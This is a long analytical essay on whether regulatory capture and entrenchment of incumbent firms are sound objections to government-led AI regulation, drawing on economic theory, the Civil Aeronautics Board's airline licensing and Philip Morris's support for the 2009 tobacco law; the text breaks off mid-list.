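# Regulatory capture and incumbent advantage as objections to government-led AI regulation

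## What regulatory capture is and how a rule can protect the firms it binds

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence turns a rule or a regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Scholars developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, mostly by studying the American agencies that oversaw railways, trucking, broadcasting and airlines. Entrenchment, a related idea, occurs when a rule gives incumbents (the firms already established in a market) a lasting advantage, whether or not they sought it.

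Both ideas now come up in arguments about who should govern advanced artificial intelligence. Many proposals would have governments test, license or limit the work of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. A common objection is that these companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, either by loading costs onto smaller rivals or by loosening whatever binds them. Written out as an argument, it runs roughly like this:

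1. Government-led AI governance needs binding rules, and writing them takes detailed knowledge of how AI systems work and how companies build and use them.
2. Governments have little of that knowledge. Frontier developers have most of it, so they will supply the expertise and much of the content of the rules.
3. Frontier developers also have more at stake in the rules, and more money to spend on them, than anyone who speaks for the public.
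4. The rules will therefore serve the frontier developers.

Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which an industry can pay to shift a regulator's preferences. Some of its lobbying only shifts those preferences, but some also produces information that improves the resulting policy, and the industry produces more of that information when it has a chance of winning the regulator over. In the model, a regulator immune to influence is not always best for the public. So expertise alone does not establish the objection, which depends heavily on what the companies want from the rules and how often they get it.

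### Why an industry would want regulation

The American economist George Stigler treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. In his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He saw rules that plainly hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use the state's power to coerce: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new firms, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to see margarine suppressed) and price-fixing.

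Stigler argued that industries often prefer other kinds of government help to cash. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised what buyers paid for petroleum products by about $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion from the treasury, except that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with the new refiners it attracted. Stigler concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of new firms.

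Stigler used as evidence the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railways with short average hauls had the most to lose. Across the 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were stricter where rail hauls were short, and looser where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while a truck that served one station could carry 14,000. That difference is hard to justify on road-safety grounds. The national pattern is weaker evidence, because it links the limits to the groups that benefited but doesn't trace how those groups obtained them.

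Democracies often grant such favours even though the losers far outnumber the winners. Stigler's explanation owes much to the economist Mancur Olson's book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). According to ProMarket (2021), an online magazine on competition and regulation, Stigler took from Olson the point that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a scattered public. The oil import quota's $5 billion cost, for example, came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, which is too little to make most people learn about the quota or campaign against it, while a refiner with millions at stake will hire a lobbyist.

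Olson's logic is weaker where the losers are also organised. A rule that protected the largest AI developers would hurt smaller developers, their investors and the firms that sell them computing power, all of which can afford lobbyists too. Stigler allowed for such resistance from other industries, and also found that small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights worth 11.4% of their daily oil input, and the largest only 3.8%. An industry can win protection without its biggest members taking most of it. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article, and gives as the main example its line about regulation being "acquired by the industry".

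Firms that want a rule for selfish reasons also do better with allies who want it for moral ones. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists and other evangelical Christians in the United States campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained customers when the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law and then helped to enforce it, while the bootleggers lobbied quietly. Neither group had any reason to ask for a Sunday tax on alcohol instead, though it might have cut drinking as much and also raised money.

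The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the phrase to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and incumbent firms as the bootleggers. The comparison does not settle whether a rule is good, because the Baptists could be right about the harm from drink however much the bootleggers earned from the ban. It also covers very different relationships. Yandle later acknowledged, in a book with a present-day economist named Adam Smith, that in some coalitions the two groups happen to want the same law, while in others the bootleggers pay for the Baptists' campaign. Only the payments are evidence of more than a shared goal. Economists use Yandle's phrase widely, but they have not systematically tested it as a theory of which coalitions win.

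### How a costly rule can pay

Firms sometimes ask for rules that bind them, which is puzzling because a safety rule costs them money, whereas a tariff or an import quota costs its beneficiaries nothing. The usual explanation is that a firm can gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive smaller ones out. Predatory pricing is expensive for the large firm, which loses the most because it sells the most, and any reward comes later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

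Their model has one large firm that sets the price and a fringe of small firms that accept it. When the small firms' marginal cost goes up (the cost of producing one more unit), they produce less and the price rises. The large firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If the large firm keeps its output steady, the size of the price rise is

price rise = rise in small firms' marginal cost ÷ (1 + d ÷ (s × m))

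where d is the elasticity of demand (how sharply buyers cut back when the price goes up), s is the elasticity of the small firms' supply, and m is the small firms' share of the market. Take d = 0.5, s = 1 and m = 0.5. A rule that adds $10 to the small firms' marginal cost then raises the price by $5, and the large firm profits if the rule adds less than $5 to its own average cost. If buyers are more sensitive, with d = 2, the price rises by only $2 and the large firm has much less room to gain.

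Many of the costs of obeying a rule are fixed, so they are about the same for a small firm as for a large one. A safety report, for example, may take the same staff whether the product has a thousand users or a hundred million. A fixed cost does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so a small firm already in business carries on much as before unless the expense ruins it. Fixed costs mainly affect firms deciding whether to enter the market, because a potential entrant looks at average cost, which includes them, as Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) pointed out in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*.

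In an invented example, one incumbent dominates a market. An entrant expects to make $30 million a year in profit, and its arrival would cost the incumbent $200 million a year in lost sales and lower prices. The government considers a safety rule that would cost every firm $40 million a year to obey.

| | Entrant's expected profit | Does the entrant come in? | Incumbent's compliance cost | Incumbent's loss to the entrant | Incumbent's position compared with no rule |
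|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $30M | Yes | $0 | $200M | – |
| Rule binds every firm | –$10M | No | $40M | $0 | $160M better off |
| Rule exempts small firms | $30M | Yes | $40M | $200M | $40M worse off |

If the rule binds everyone, the entrant would lose $10 million a year, so it stays out. The incumbent pays $40 million to avoid losing $200 million. If the rule exempts small firms, the entrant comes in, as it would have without the rule, and the incumbent is $40 million worse off.

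The incumbent in this example would prefer a rule that costs just over $30 million to a stricter one, because that is enough to keep the entrant out and every dollar beyond it is wasted. The example also suggests that an incumbent's response to an exemption for small firms can help reveal its motive. If it wants the rule as a barrier, it has a strong reason to fight the exemption. If it accepts the exemption, it may still have selfish reasons to back the rule, such as heading off a harsher law or reassuring customers, but shutting out small entrants is a poor explanation for its support.

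A rule that costs each firm $40 million a year deters only firms that expected to earn less than that. Suppose that entering the frontier AI market requires an investment of $5 billion and that an entrant expects a yearly profit of $1 billion. The rule would take 4% of that profit and would rarely change the decision to enter. A rule written for frontier developers could still keep out small developers with thin margins if it applied to them. At the frontier, the rules that can exclude firms are those whose burden has little to do with paperwork, such as a licence that an official can refuse, a delay of many months while competitors move ahead, or a condition that some kinds of developer cannot meet at any price. For example, a company that publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could not obey a duty to switch off every copy of a model, however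 much it spent.

### Added rules, weakened rules and unsought advantages

Stigler's truck limits and the incumbent's $160 million both involve capture that adds regulation to keep competitors out. An industry, or its largest members, obtains a standard or a licensing system (a rule that forbids developing or releasing a product without prior government approval). Business slang for such a barrier, or for anything else that protects a firm from competitors, is a "moat."

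Industry influence can also weaken regulation by leaving rules absent, lax or unenforced. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this "corrosive capture" and observe that most public and academic discussion of capture in recent decades has focused on it. In one of their examples, two US federal banking agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised, which removed one layer of rules without a vote in any state. Carpenter and Moss also suggest that firms may agree more easily on weakening rules than on adding them, because nearly every firm in an industry welcomes lower compliance costs, while a barrier to entry helps some and hurts others.

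The difference matters because the two problems need opposite remedies. Repealing a rule that serves only as a barrier lets competitors in, but repealing a safety rule that lobbyists have already weakened completes their work by removing whatever protection is left.

A rule can also entrench large firms without anyone seeking that result. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the views of Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended and softened Stigler's theory. In Peltzman's account, a rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms. American law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, an expense that established companies can bear far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer after the financial crisis, brought heavy administrative costs, and many smaller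 banks left the market. Even if no large firm planned these effects, a legislator who cares about competition has good reason to fix such rules, perhaps by exempting small firms.

A single law can combine all of these. Large firms may lobby to soften its main duties, and the remaining duties may still burden small firms most. An observer who calls the whole law capture will struggle to say whether it is too strict or too weak.

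### What it takes to show capture

Accusations of capture are much more common than good evidence for them. Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation directed consistently or repeatedly towards the regulated industry and away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They derive a three-part test from this definition. A critic should first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry. The critic should also show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

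In the invented example, the incumbent's $160 million would satisfy none of these requirements. A regulator might have written the same rule for good safety reasons, and the incumbent might have benefited only by chance. A case for capture would need more, such as evidence that an exemption for small firms would have reduced public safety very little, a memo in which the incumbent's executives call the exemption a threat to their market share, and a record of the regulator dropping it after they lobbied. Carpenter and Moss call industry benefit on its own "deeply insufficient" for a finding of capture, because accident, error or sound public policy can also produce it. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warns against circular reasoning. Noll argues that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them,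 will nearly always find them.

Salop and colleagues had argued in 1984, five years before Noll published that warning, that one rule can at once correct a market failure, raise consumers' welfare and increase some producers' profits. They found little decisive evidence at the time that the pursuit of profit was the sole explanation for rules on the environment, food or drugs. They proposed rejecting that explanation for any rule that could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring in extra profit.

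Several well-known pieces of evidence for capture seem weak when judged by the three-part test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views and would shield them from harsher laws. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a forecast by one man with an interest in the matter. They are equally careful about the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. One American telecommunications commissioner cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left about a year later for a senior job at a regulated company. This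 makes capture plausible but does not show that it occurred.

This standard is hard to meet because companies seldom write their motives down, and Carpenter and Moss concede that it may miss real cases. They accept this because they think false accusations are currently far more common. Someone who worries more about an undetected failure of AI safety than about an unfair charge against a company might reasonably act on weaker evidence, as governments often have to, but it would be a mistake to call that evidence proof. The same caution applies to companies that oppose regulation. If a developer saves money when a bill fails, that alone does not show that it captured the legislature.

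Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would gain from abolishing the rule or replacing it entirely. Only strong capture would justify the conclusion, often drawn by critics of government-led AI governance, that governments should not make the rules because companies will influence them. Carpenter and Moss thought the board that controlled entry to the airline industry until its abolition came closest to being a fully demonstrated American case, but even there they judged the proof of industry intent and action incomplete.

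### Why AI may be especially exposed

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf 2025, in *AI & Society*) argues that safety rules for AI have enormous potential for capture and that few people have examined the danger in detail. Metcalf gives three reasons for the danger. Innovation is rapid, so regulators often work from an outdated picture. Companies know far more about their systems than regulators do. And resources are concentrated in a few firms, which by Olson's logic makes it easier for them to lobby together. Metcalf worries that powerful organisations will use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. The article examines the harms that would follow and criticises several proposed remedies.

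These are reasons to expect attempts at capture, and perhaps some successes, but they don't establish whether the rules would become stricter or weaker. A regulator that depends on companies for its knowledge might adopt a standard that only the largest of them can meet, or it might equally accept their assurances that a danger is remote and do nothing. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts, whose concerns were mostly about AI rules that were absent, weak or skewed towards some goals over others.

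More recent work also emphasizes obstruction. The AI Accountability Lab's 2026 study *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted forms of corporate influence into 27 patterns and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. These instances are descriptions of influence by reporters and other writers. Carpenter and Moss's test would require evidence of how often the influence changed a rule, which the count does not provide.

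*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, gives a fuller version of the objection as part of a broader case against writing new laws for new technologies. Dickinson describes two gaps in what governments know. Governments struggle to hire and keep technical specialists; in 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise. Even a well-staffed agency would lack knowledge that exists only inside companies, such as how engineers adjust a system once people are using it and how managers weigh one goal against another. Officials who recognise these gaps ask the companies for help. The dominant firms then recommend standards that mirror their own internal practices, calling them "best practices", and competitors with less money or different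 technical designs find them hard to meet.

Dickinson's main example is California's consumer privacy law of 2018. A wealthy property developer had funded a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights. Legislators hurriedly passed their own law to head it off, partly using language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson says that industry groups won favourable definitions and exemptions, and that the costs of compliance burdened small firms more than large ones.

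The word "capture" tends to blur two effects in this case. The softer definitions may be capture by weakening, since there was purposeful lobbying and the text changed. The heavier burden on small firms is entrenchment, and Dickinson's account offers much less evidence that anyone set out to create it. Dickinson also writes that nobody need have acted in bad faith, and that the law meaningfully expanded people's rights. If so, it is at most a case of weak capture, and Californians were better off with the law than without it. That fits poorly with Dickinson's conclusion that the real choice is between the status quo and whatever Google might want the law to be.

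Dickinson would instead leave new technologies mostly to general law on fraud, contracts and injury, which courts extend case by case. This would leave fewer specialised statutes and agencies to capture. But Dickinson also lists the ability to litigate over what rules mean as an advantage of large technology firms, and they would keep that advantage in court. And if the greater danger is that firms use capture to weaken rules, a policy of making few new rules would give them much of what they might otherwise have lobbied for.

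## Airline licences under the Civil Aeronautics Board, 1938–1978

From 1938 to 1978, a company needed a federal licence to fly passengers on major routes between American states, and further permission to add a route or change a fare. The Civil Aeronautics Board made these decisions for nearly all of that period. Airlines had lobbied for the system, and a lawyer for their trade association drafted the legislation, according to *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) by Michael Levine, a law professor and former attorney at the board.

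### How the board decided who could fly

Airlines that could show they already ran scheduled services in 1938 received certificates on that basis. They included United, American and TWA, and became known as the "trunk" airlines because they flew the main interstate routes.

A new airline had to be "fit, willing and able" to operate and had to prove that the "public convenience and necessity" required its service. *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), a briefing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, explains that the applicant bore the burden of proof and that the law allowed competition only as far as the sound development of air transport needed it.

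If the board agreed to hear an application, an administrative law judge took evidence and the board's members, usually five, decided. Airlines already in business could join the proceedings and argue against the newcomer. When fourteen companies applied to start air freight services in 1946, the established passenger airlines or their trade association opposed all of them. A successful applicant received a certificate that named the end points of each route and the stops between them, and sometimes banned nonstop flights. The board also had to approve every fare change. It held airlines on the same route to the same price, so a newcomer could not count on winning passengers by charging less.

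The test of need gave existing airlines their best argument against newcomers. If a newcomer applied to fly a busy route, it would take some of their passengers, and they could present this as damage to a system that the board had a duty to develop. On a quiet route, the applicant would struggle to prove that anyone needed it. In 1977, a Senate committee approved a reform bill stating that the "diversion of revenue or traffic from another air carrier" did not in itself count against an application.

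The board could also keep an airline out by delaying its application. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly between the Los Angeles and New York areas for $79. Levine calculated at the time that World would earn 30 to 40% on its investment with a quarter to a third of its seats empty. The board gave the application a low priority because the service would duplicate existing flights, then dismissed it under a rule that any application it had not heard within three years lapsed. World later applied again with a fare of $89, when the standard fare was $174.

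Factors other than industry pressure also influenced these decisions. According to an account published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the board often reached a position because of precedent or politics, and its staff then struggled to write a plausible justification.

### How many newcomers the board refused

Accounts of the period often say that the board never licensed a new trunk airline. Ascik reports that the board had received 79 applications for trunk certificates since 1950 and approved none. Levine likewise found that it had not licensed any new long-haul domestic airline in 38 years, while the industry had grown more than a hundredfold. It is safer to describe the applications as "not approved" than as "refused", because the board could let an application lapse without a hearing, as it did with World's.

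Ascik counted 86 airlines that had joined the industry as a whole since 1938, but the board confined newcomers to charters, local services and other business that mostly did not compete with the trunk airlines. Companies that flew only small aircraft needed no certificate. The main exception to the board's limits on newcomers was the route from New York to San Juan in Puerto Rico, where it gave a former cargo carrier a permanent passenger licence in the 1950s. Fares on the route immediately fell by half.

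### What passengers paid

The board had no power over airlines that flew only within one state, and California and Texas were large enough to support such airlines. This gave economists something they rarely have when they study a national rule, which is a similar market outside it. Levine first drew attention to California's fares in a law review article in 1965. These are the prices he reported in early 1976, with approximate distances:

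| Route | Distance | Fare set by the board | Fare on an airline within the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 340 miles | $44 | $22.50 |
| Dallas–San Antonio | 250 miles | $37 | $25 in business hours, $15 on nights and weekends |
| Boston–Washington | 400 miles | $51 | – |

Other researchers tried to estimate the gap nationwide. William Jordan, an economist who compared Californian routes with those in the Northeast, concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47% lower without the board, although Reason's *Trends* (1973) noted that the comparison rested on a rather limited set of cases. Keeler (1972), in *Airline Regulation and Market Performance*, built a model of airline costs and used it to predict competitive fares on 30 major routes. Actual fares in 1968 were 20 to 95% above the predictions, and a rough update for 1972 put the range at 48 to 84%.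 The model also predicted Californian fares quite accurately, but there were few routes to test it on. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the study in 1977 and found its assumptions and methods generally valid.

According to Ascik, defenders of the board replied that the intrastate airlines had an easier job because they flew mostly on busy routes, had no duty to serve small towns and covered a small area, which saved the expense of putting crews up overnight. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but not why the board's fare from Los Angeles to San Francisco was double the intrastate fare, since the traffic and distance were the same. Boston–Washington was also a busy route, and its fare per mile was close to the board's fare per mile in California.

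Airlines also argued that high fares on long routes paid for flights to small towns. Levine answered that since the mid-1960s the board had let trunk airlines drop almost any town they liked. After an initial round of withdrawals, he said, nearly all of them kept serving the remaining towns because the flights made money. When the board suggested that United leave some smaller cities in Oregon and California, United fought to keep them.

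California also regulated its airlines. The state's utilities commission controlled intrastate fares throughout, and entry from September 1965, according to *An Evaluation of Intrastate Airline Regulation in California*. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of regulation, and it shows most clearly that federal regulation was expensive.

The licence protected the trunk airlines' position much better than their profits. Despite high fares, airline profit margins were around 3 to 4% by the late 1970s, and Ascik ranked the airlines last for return on investment among the country's top thirty industries. The board set fares but not the number of flights, so airlines competed by flying more often. Suppose a flight on a 150-seat aircraft costs $9,000. At a fare of $75 the airline breaks even with 120 passengers, and at $100 it needs only 90. If the board fixes the fare at $100, airlines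 will keep adding flights until each carries about 90 people. Passengers then pay $25 more for an emptier plane, and the airline earns no more than before.

### How the system ended

In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired a subcommittee that oversaw federal agencies, opened an investigation of the board. The immediate cause was new board guidelines that would have ended cheap charter fares across the Atlantic. Stephen Breyer, a lawyer on the committee's staff and later a Supreme Court justice, assisted Kennedy. The subcommittee held ten days of hearings with 72 witnesses and sent detailed questionnaires to the airlines and the board, as Kennedy (1976) recounted in *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*. The low fares in California and Texas received wide publicity, and the subcommittee's report called for deregulation.

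The board itself switched to supporting deregulation in 1976, when its chairman was John Robson, a lawyer appointed by President Ford. In 1977 President Carter replaced Robson with Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist and a leading authority on regulation. Kahn (1986), in *The Theory and Application of Regulation*, recalled that he had meant to deregulate gradually, partly because an industry that had lived in a "protectionist hothouse" would need time to adjust. After some months he concluded that partial deregulation created more problems than it solved.

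Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, by 82 votes to 4 in the Senate and 356 to 6 in the House. The act phased out federal control of entry and fares by 1983, and the board closed on 1 January 1985. Most of the industry had fought the change, but Kennedy claimed some support from airlines in a debate published in the policy magazine Regulation (1977).

In a 1976 article, Levine predicted that reform would fail because the airlines, the aircraft manufacturers, the regulators and many members of Congress all had a stake in the system. For example, United still flew to two small towns in Nevada, a state represented by Senator Howard Cannon, who chaired the aviation subcommittee. Two years later, Cannon helped steer deregulation through the Senate.

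### Whether deregulation refutes the theory

The Civil Aeronautics Board helped to abolish itself over the airline industry's objections, which is hard to explain if regulation exists to serve an industry, as Stigler argued. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, concluded that the episode was "flatly inconsistent" with both Stigler's theory and capture. The gains went to passengers, a large, scattered group that should have been the easiest to ignore, and the losers included a well-organised and well-funded industry.

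Levine rejected the explanation that Kahn was an exception, a professor whose secure job left him free to give up an agency's power. Robson and Kahn's successor were both practising lawyers, and the board's career staff also came to support deregulation. Levine proposed instead that Congress had made an honest mistake in 1938, during the Depression, when many companies were failing, few people trusted markets, and nobody yet knew what long-term regulation would do to a new industry. Senator Pat McCarran, who managed the bill in the Senate, said that a second airline could join United between Chicago and Salt Lake City if there was enough traffic for both, and he denied that the bill would leave any line "frozen" in place. In Levine's account, later research and the example of California exposed the mistake, and Congress corrected it.

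The speeches are weak evidence of what Congress wanted, since a politician doing the airlines a favour would have said much the same. Levine's account is also consistent with the board being captured after 1938. McCarran promised that the board would admit newcomers where traffic justified it, but the board then approved no new trunk airline during decades of rapid growth. The 1978 act counts heavily against the view that a captured regulator stays captured, though it does not show that the board served the public before reform began.

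Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, defended the economic theory of regulation by arguing that it can predict the end of regulation as well as its beginning, because an industry will stop defending a system that no longer pays. Baily (1989), in *Summary of the Papers*, sets out Peltzman's evidence. Until the late 1960s, regulation brought airlines and their employees extra returns worth about 10% of revenue. Competition on service then eroded these returns, and the share of seats filled fell from 63% in the 1950s to 48% in the early 1970s. Peltzman argued that by 1978 the airlines had nothing left to protect.

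Levine and Roger Noll disputed this when Peltzman presented the paper, arguing that the benefits of regulation to the airlines were rising when it ended. The choice of years may explain part of the disagreement. The early 1970s were poor for the industry, while Kahn's *Is it Time to Re‐regulate the Airline Industry?* describes 1978 and 1979 as profitable. Noll also objected that Peltzman had tested his theory against only one rival, the traditional view that regulation corrects market failures, and had left out a large body of work on voting and political behaviour.

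Another difficulty for Peltzman's explanation is that most airlines fought to keep a system that supposedly no longer helped them. Levine had suggested a reason in 1976: a manager may prefer running a struggling airline to going out of business. An industry's average profit can therefore be a poor guide to how hard its members will fight to keep regulation. Trucking is an even harder case, and Peltzman accepted that it did not fit his theory. Congress deregulated trucking when regulation was raising unionised truckers' wages by more than 30% and the premium was growing.

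Falling returns probably weakened the airlines' resistance, but they do not explain why senators took up deregulation or why the board joined them. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk gave more weight to politics in their 1985 book *The Politics of Deregulation*. In their account, as McDonnell summarises it in *What caused airline deregulation*, industry had captured the agencies, and politicians used hearings and new appointments to hold them accountable. This explanation fits the order of events better than Peltzman's, since the board changed course only after Congress had begun to investigate it and a president had chosen a new chairman.

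The older airlines kept some advantages after the licence was abolished. The American Prospect (1992) reported that World Airways could fly between Newark and Los Angeles for up to 20% less than American or United, and still went out of business. The large airlines had national networks that fed passengers through hub airports, and they could cut fares on just the routes a newcomer entered. American, United and Delta, the three largest US airlines in 2026, all received their original certificates because they were already flying in 1938. The licence may have helped them reach that size, but economies of scale might have favoured them even without it.

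### Comparison with a licence for AI developers

A licence for frontier AI developers would share some of the features that made the airline system restrictive. Officials could refuse or delay an application. They would also depend on the knowledge of existing companies, which would have good reasons to argue that a newcomer was unsuitable.

The largest difference between the board's licences and an AI safety licence is their purpose. The board's test of need was a much greater barrier to airlines than its test of competence, and a separate agency eventually took over certifying that aircraft and airlines were safe, as the economists Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose point out. An AI licence that depended only on whether a developer could control the dangers of its models would be more like that safety certificate. It would start to resemble the board's system if officials could also consider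 whether the country needed another AI developer, or whether a new one would harm existing ones. A safety licence would not have to come with price controls either, so licensed companies could still undercut each other.

A safety licence would be harder to judge from outside, however. Anyone could compare a $44 ticket with a $22.50 one, and Levine thought the examples of California and Texas were probably indispensable in persuading sceptics. If a national licence covered every frontier developer, there would be no unlicensed American developers to compare them with. Even if there were, a few years without a disaster would not prove that the licence was unnecessary. Both critics and the regulator would therefore find it harder to show whether the regulator was protecting incumbents.

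Correction might also come too late in AI. The airline system lasted forty years, but World Airways could still propose much the same service years after the board dismissed its first application. An AI company that waited three years for a hearing could find that the models it had planned to build were already obsolete.

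## Philip Morris and the US tobacco law of 2009

In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority to regulate cigarettes and other tobacco products. Philip Morris USA, the country's largest cigarette maker and a subsidiary of Altria, had campaigned for FDA regulation since 2000, while its main rivals opposed the bill. Its campaign is the closest parallel in an older industry to AI companies' requests for government regulation.

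Philip Morris had opposed the FDA a few years earlier. When the agency claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA that power. Soon after winning, the company began to call for regulation. It backed two bills in 2001, which failed, and another in 2004, which passed the Senate but not the House. On 15 February 2007, Senator Edward Kennedy, who had led the airline hearings of 1975, and Representative Henry Waxman introduced a new version, which became the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act.

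### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Philip Morris sold 50.4% of American cigarettes in the last quarter of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. Its Marlboro brand outsold all the brands of R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard combined.

These rivals expected the law to freeze everyone's market share. Advertising limits would make it harder for smaller brands to win over Marlboro smokers, and federal review would slow the launch of new products. Lorillard called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", as CBS News reported in *Tobacco Bill's Big Winner*. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds told Convenience Store News, in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, that it was the most anti-competitive bill Congress had passed in decades. Both companies were based in North Carolina, and the state's two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, tried to delay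 the vote.

Philip Morris publicly said it wanted predictable rules and a legal path for less harmful products. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer quoted in Alston & Bird's *Marc Scheineson Quoted by Dow Jones* (2009), thought the company was gambling that it could survive whatever the FDA imposed and that "some of their weaker competitors cannot survive it". He was guessing at the company's motives, and its rivals had their own reasons to call the bill a plot.

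### Motives in the company's internal documents

Better evidence exists because a 1998 settlement with 46 states forced cigarette makers to release internal documents. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched Philip Morris's papers from October 1998 onwards and analysed about 3,000 that related to FDA regulation.

They concluded that Philip Morris mainly wanted to repair its reputation. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company again. The company's bad name was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. Executives also hoped for more favourable treatment in the courts. In a company poll that month, 50% of adults had an unfavourable view of Philip Morris, but only 35% did once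 they knew it supported FDA regulation.

Philip Morris also thought that some regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one. To keep the law mild, its outside lawyers drafted model bills, and its staff gave members of Congress wording to use. When its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, learned that one draft would repeal a clause protecting cigarette makers from certain state lawsuits, he told the senator's staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill any such bill.

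Philip Morris tried to hide how closely it was involved. Its public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, a letter to colleagues and a newspaper article for the sponsor of one of the 2001 bills, while Parrish told the Washington Post that the company did not back the bill. Opposition from other tobacco companies helped hide Philip Morris's role, and one of its lawyers told a congressman that this opposition was "actually a good thing" because it would keep the effort from looking pro-tobacco.

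McDaniel and Malone report no document in which Philip Morris planned to use regulation against Reynolds or Lorillard. That counts against the rivals' theory, since the company's staff wrote frankly about so much else. But most of the relevant papers date from 2000 and 2001, and when McDaniel and Malone searched the archive, it held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004. The papers are therefore evidence of what the company wanted from the earlier bills, but they contain very little about why it supported the one that passed.

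### What Philip Morris asked for and what Congress passed

The final law was a good deal stricter than the one Philip Morris had sought in 2001.

| Issue | Philip Morris's position in 2001 | The 2009 act |
|---|---|---|
| "Light" and similar labels | Keep them | Bans them |
| Health warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Requires large warnings with pictures |
| Changes to cigarettes | The FDA should not be able to spoil the taste or remove all nicotine | The FDA can cut nicotine to non-addictive levels, but only Congress can remove it entirely |
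| Products sold as less harmful | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Judges them by the effect on the whole population |
| Lawsuits | Keep the existing protection from some state claims | Leaves the companies' liability as it was |

The health case for the law rested on these stricter terms. Matthew Myers led the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of the bill's main backers. In *FDA legislation* (2007), he wrote that 63 national health organisations and more than 300 state and local ones supported the bill. He pointed out that the same health leaders had opposed the 2001 bills, so it was Philip Morris that had changed its position. He argued that they should judge the bill by whether it would save lives, regardless of which company supported it.

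Myers cited the opposition of every other tobacco company as evidence that the bill was bad for the industry. This argument is weak, because those companies would have objected just as strongly to a bill that merely moved their customers to Philip Morris.

Some health researchers were suspicious of the bill. In UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation enhance its image* (2005), Ruth Malone warned against any FDA bill that the world's largest tobacco company found palatable. Philip Morris's own research had found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. Joel Nitzkin, a public health physician quoted by Landman of the lobbying watchdog PR Watch, called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris". He said it protected existing tobacco products and made it harder to introduce newer ones that might do less harm.

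### How the law exempted existing products

Nitzkin's complaint concerned the law's treatment of new products. In the text published by govinfo, the federal government's archive of laws, a tobacco product counts as new if it was not on the American market on 15 February 2007, or if its maker has changed it since, even in a single ingredient. Three sets of rules follow from that date:

- A product on sale that day, and unchanged since, can stay on the market without any review.
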